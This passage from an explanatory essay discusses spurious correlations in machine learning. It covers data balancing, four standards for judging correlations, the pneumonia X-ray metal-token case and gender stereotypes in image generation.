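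Schwartz and Stanovsky also object that models need some of these correlations. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and writers who mention one rarely say whether it was welcome. Readers have to assume the most likely context, and a model trained on perfectly balanced data would have no basis for doing so. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social stereotypes, which they don't want models to rely on.

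They suggest adding more negation, sarcasm and metaphor to training data to teach models how context changes meaning. They also want models to abstain or ask when a text is ambiguous. A RoBERTa model was instead 99.99% confident that a sentence was positive when it stated only that a film had been surprisingly different from the writer's expectations. They also propose replacing large fine-tuning sets with a few examples or none, which would expose a model to fewer accidental patterns from data collection.

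A small set of examples also creates spurious correlations by chance. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) calculates the chance that an irrelevant yes-or-no feature, present half of the time, has the same value in all n positive examples. That chance is 2^(1−n), or one in eight for four examples. If the feature must also have the opposite value in four negative examples, the chance falls to one in 128, but about eight of every 1,000 such features would still separate the labels perfectly. The risk is probably smaller when the examples are in a prompt, where Zhou and colleagues found weaker effects than in fine-tuning. But few-shot learning can't remove biases from pretraining, as Schwartz and Stanovsky acknowledge.

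### When balancing works

Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) worked out conditions under which balancing succeeds in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*. They study joint balancing, which gives each example the weight P(Y)P(Z)/P(Y, Z), where Y is the label and Z the unwanted attribute. Suppose a dataset has 500 reviews that mention food, 400 of them positive, and 500 that don't, 200 of them positive. The weights are 0.75 for positive food reviews, 2 for negative food reviews, 1.5 for other positive reviews and 0.67 for other negative reviews. After weighting, 60% of the reviews are positive whether or not they mention food. Unlike the rule for competency problems, joint balancing does not require the positive share to be 50%.

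The researchers tested balancing on pictures of handwritten digits. A model had to classify each digit as small or large, and a strip of coloured noise in each picture gave a misleading clue. The table shows accuracy on test pictures without the misleading correlations.

| Training data | Overall accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Colour correlates with the digit | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Balanced | 88.0% | 83.6% |
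| Balanced for colour, but a green cross also correlates with the digit | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Balanced, but the colour depends on both the digit and the unwanted attribute | 67.2% | 0.0% |

Balancing worked when there was one unwanted attribute and the model could separate it from the digit. It failed when a second clue remained, or when a single feature carried information about both the label and the attribute. In photographs of celebrities, where blond hair correlates with gender, balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 31.4% to 67.4%, still well below the overall accuracy of 83.9%. Further tests suggested that there was another confounder the researchers had not identified.

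Schrouff and colleagues also prove that balancing is not generally the same as removing the cause of a correlation. For example, if the label depends on a text's content, balancing can create a new correlation between that content and the unwanted attribute. The label is then a collider, like the decision to post a photograph of a dog or a sunset.

Even successful balancing may leave a feature detectable in the model's activations. Joshi and colleagues added "!!" to some sentence pairs so that it usually went with one label, then balanced the data. They measured how easily a simple classifier could detect each feature in the activations. The value for "!!" fell from 47.6 to 10.2, but the value for word overlap between the two sentences barely changed, from 3.5 to 3.6. Word overlap is a necessary feature because a model can't determine whether one sentence follows from another without information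 about which words they share.

### Four standards

In practice, few researchers use a causal definition. Bell and Wang examined 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and shortcuts, and only 12 used one. Most used one or more of four other standards to judge correlations.

| Standard | Models should use correlations that | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisability | hold in new data | 126 (44%) |
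| Relevance | matter for the task | 104 (36%) |
| Harmfulness | cause no social or ethical harm | 80 (28%) |
| Human-likeness | a person would use | 53 (18%) |

Bell and Wang argue that each of these standards depends on a choice that researchers often leave unstated. No correlation holds in all possible data, so someone has to choose which new data matter. Relevance depends on how narrowly the developer defines the task. One ImageNet picture shows an angler holding a tench, and only the fish is relevant because "tench" is the only correct label. Judging human-likeness requires knowing how people see, but most psychological research has studied people in Western, industrialised countries. To judge whether a correlation is harmful, researchers must decide which harms count.

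### The metal token

Bell and Wang illustrate the standards with the pneumonia model that learned to detect a metal token on chest X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) made a weaker claim in the original study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They saw the token in heatmaps from a separate network, which they had trained to identify the hospital, and inferred that a pneumonia model could also use such clues.

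About 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), so ranking patients by hospital alone predicted pneumonia with an AUROC of 0.861. A network trained on X-rays from both places reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

The token is irrelevant because it has nothing to do with the lungs. Its correlation with pneumonia generalises to new patients at the same hospitals but probably not to patients in Indiana. No radiologist would diagnose pneumonia from a token, although a doctor might reasonably consider how common the disease is at a particular hospital. The shortcut could do harm if the model missed pneumonia in patients from a hospital with few cases. The token can therefore count as spurious by all four standards, but by generalisability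 only if someone plans to use the model elsewhere.

Balancing helped here. Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each source, with the same overall rate of pneumonia but different rates at the two sources.

| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUROC, same sources | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |

The balanced model looked worse in the ordinary test but did about equally well in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia.

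Covering up the token would probably have achieved much less, because most regions of an X-ray were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Similarly, many different words can indicate that a review is about food. Balancing by hospital leaves other confounders in place. Within Mount Sinai, a network could perfectly distinguish X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, and pneumonia rates differed between the two.

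### Nurses and chief executives

The standards conflict in another of Bell and Wang's examples. An image generator may show mostly women when prompted for a nurse and mostly men when prompted for a chief executive. Most nurses worldwide are women and most heads of large American companies are men, so these correlations hold in new data. They are also human-like, because many people would picture the same thing. But gender is not part of either job, and the pictures reinforce a stereotype.

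The developer has to settle this conflict by deciding what the pictures are for, because the data may already be accurate and better data can't settle it. Someone illustrating an article about today's hospitals may want realistic proportions, while a careers website may want to show that anyone can become a nurse. Balancing also requires a target, such as equal numbers or the actual share of women in the profession, and the goal of avoiding harm doesn't by itself determine which target is right.

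### From words to concepts

The z-statistic works at least as well for concepts as for words. Suppose 100 food words each appear in 400 reviews, 52% of them positive, and no review contains more than one of these words. Each word has a z of only 0.8, so testing the words one at a time reveals no significant correlation. The concept of food appears in all 40,000 reviews and has a z of 8.

The premise behind the statistic is harder to extend to concepts. Context can reverse the effect of almost any word, but a concept may already include the context. "The reviewer is satisfied" is a concept, and requiring it to be unrelated to the rating would make the task meaningless. Concepts such as good value fall between food and satisfaction, and deciding which of them a model may use requires knowledge of the task. Zhou and colleagues relied on such knowledge when they chose their concepts. Their measure,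 Bias@C, is also less strict than the rule for competency problems, because it can be zero even if most food reviews are positive.

Eisenstein's argument applies almost unchanged to concepts, because "pizza" and "sushi" in his grammar already stand for topics that a writer could express in many ways. Balancing every combination becomes even harder, since just 20 concepts, each present or absent, can combine in more than a million ways, and most labelled datasets have too few texts to balance them all.

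Concepts are also difficult to separate from the label. Words such as "soggy" and "delicious" are evidence of both, just as the colour depended on both the digit and the unwanted attribute. This may be one reason rebalancing only partly reduced the biases that Zhou and colleagues measured. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) warns that rewriting texts is also risky, because people asked to avoid negation may introduce another shortcut.

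Later work has made some progress by using knowledge of the task. Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, trained models to predict diagnoses from clinical notes. They knew that the diagnosis should not depend on which caregiver wrote the note, so they used a language model to simulate how other caregivers might have written it. The resulting models were more accurate on data unlike the training set than models trained with existing methods for ignoring such attributes. But as with joint balancing, the researchers had to identify the unwanted attribute first.

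The definitions of spurious correlation are incomplete for pretraining. Most concern a feature and a label, but *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) points out that pretraining has no label for a particular task. A developer could instead balance how often two concepts co-occur, but the experiment with the months of the year suggests that a model might still connect them through other words.
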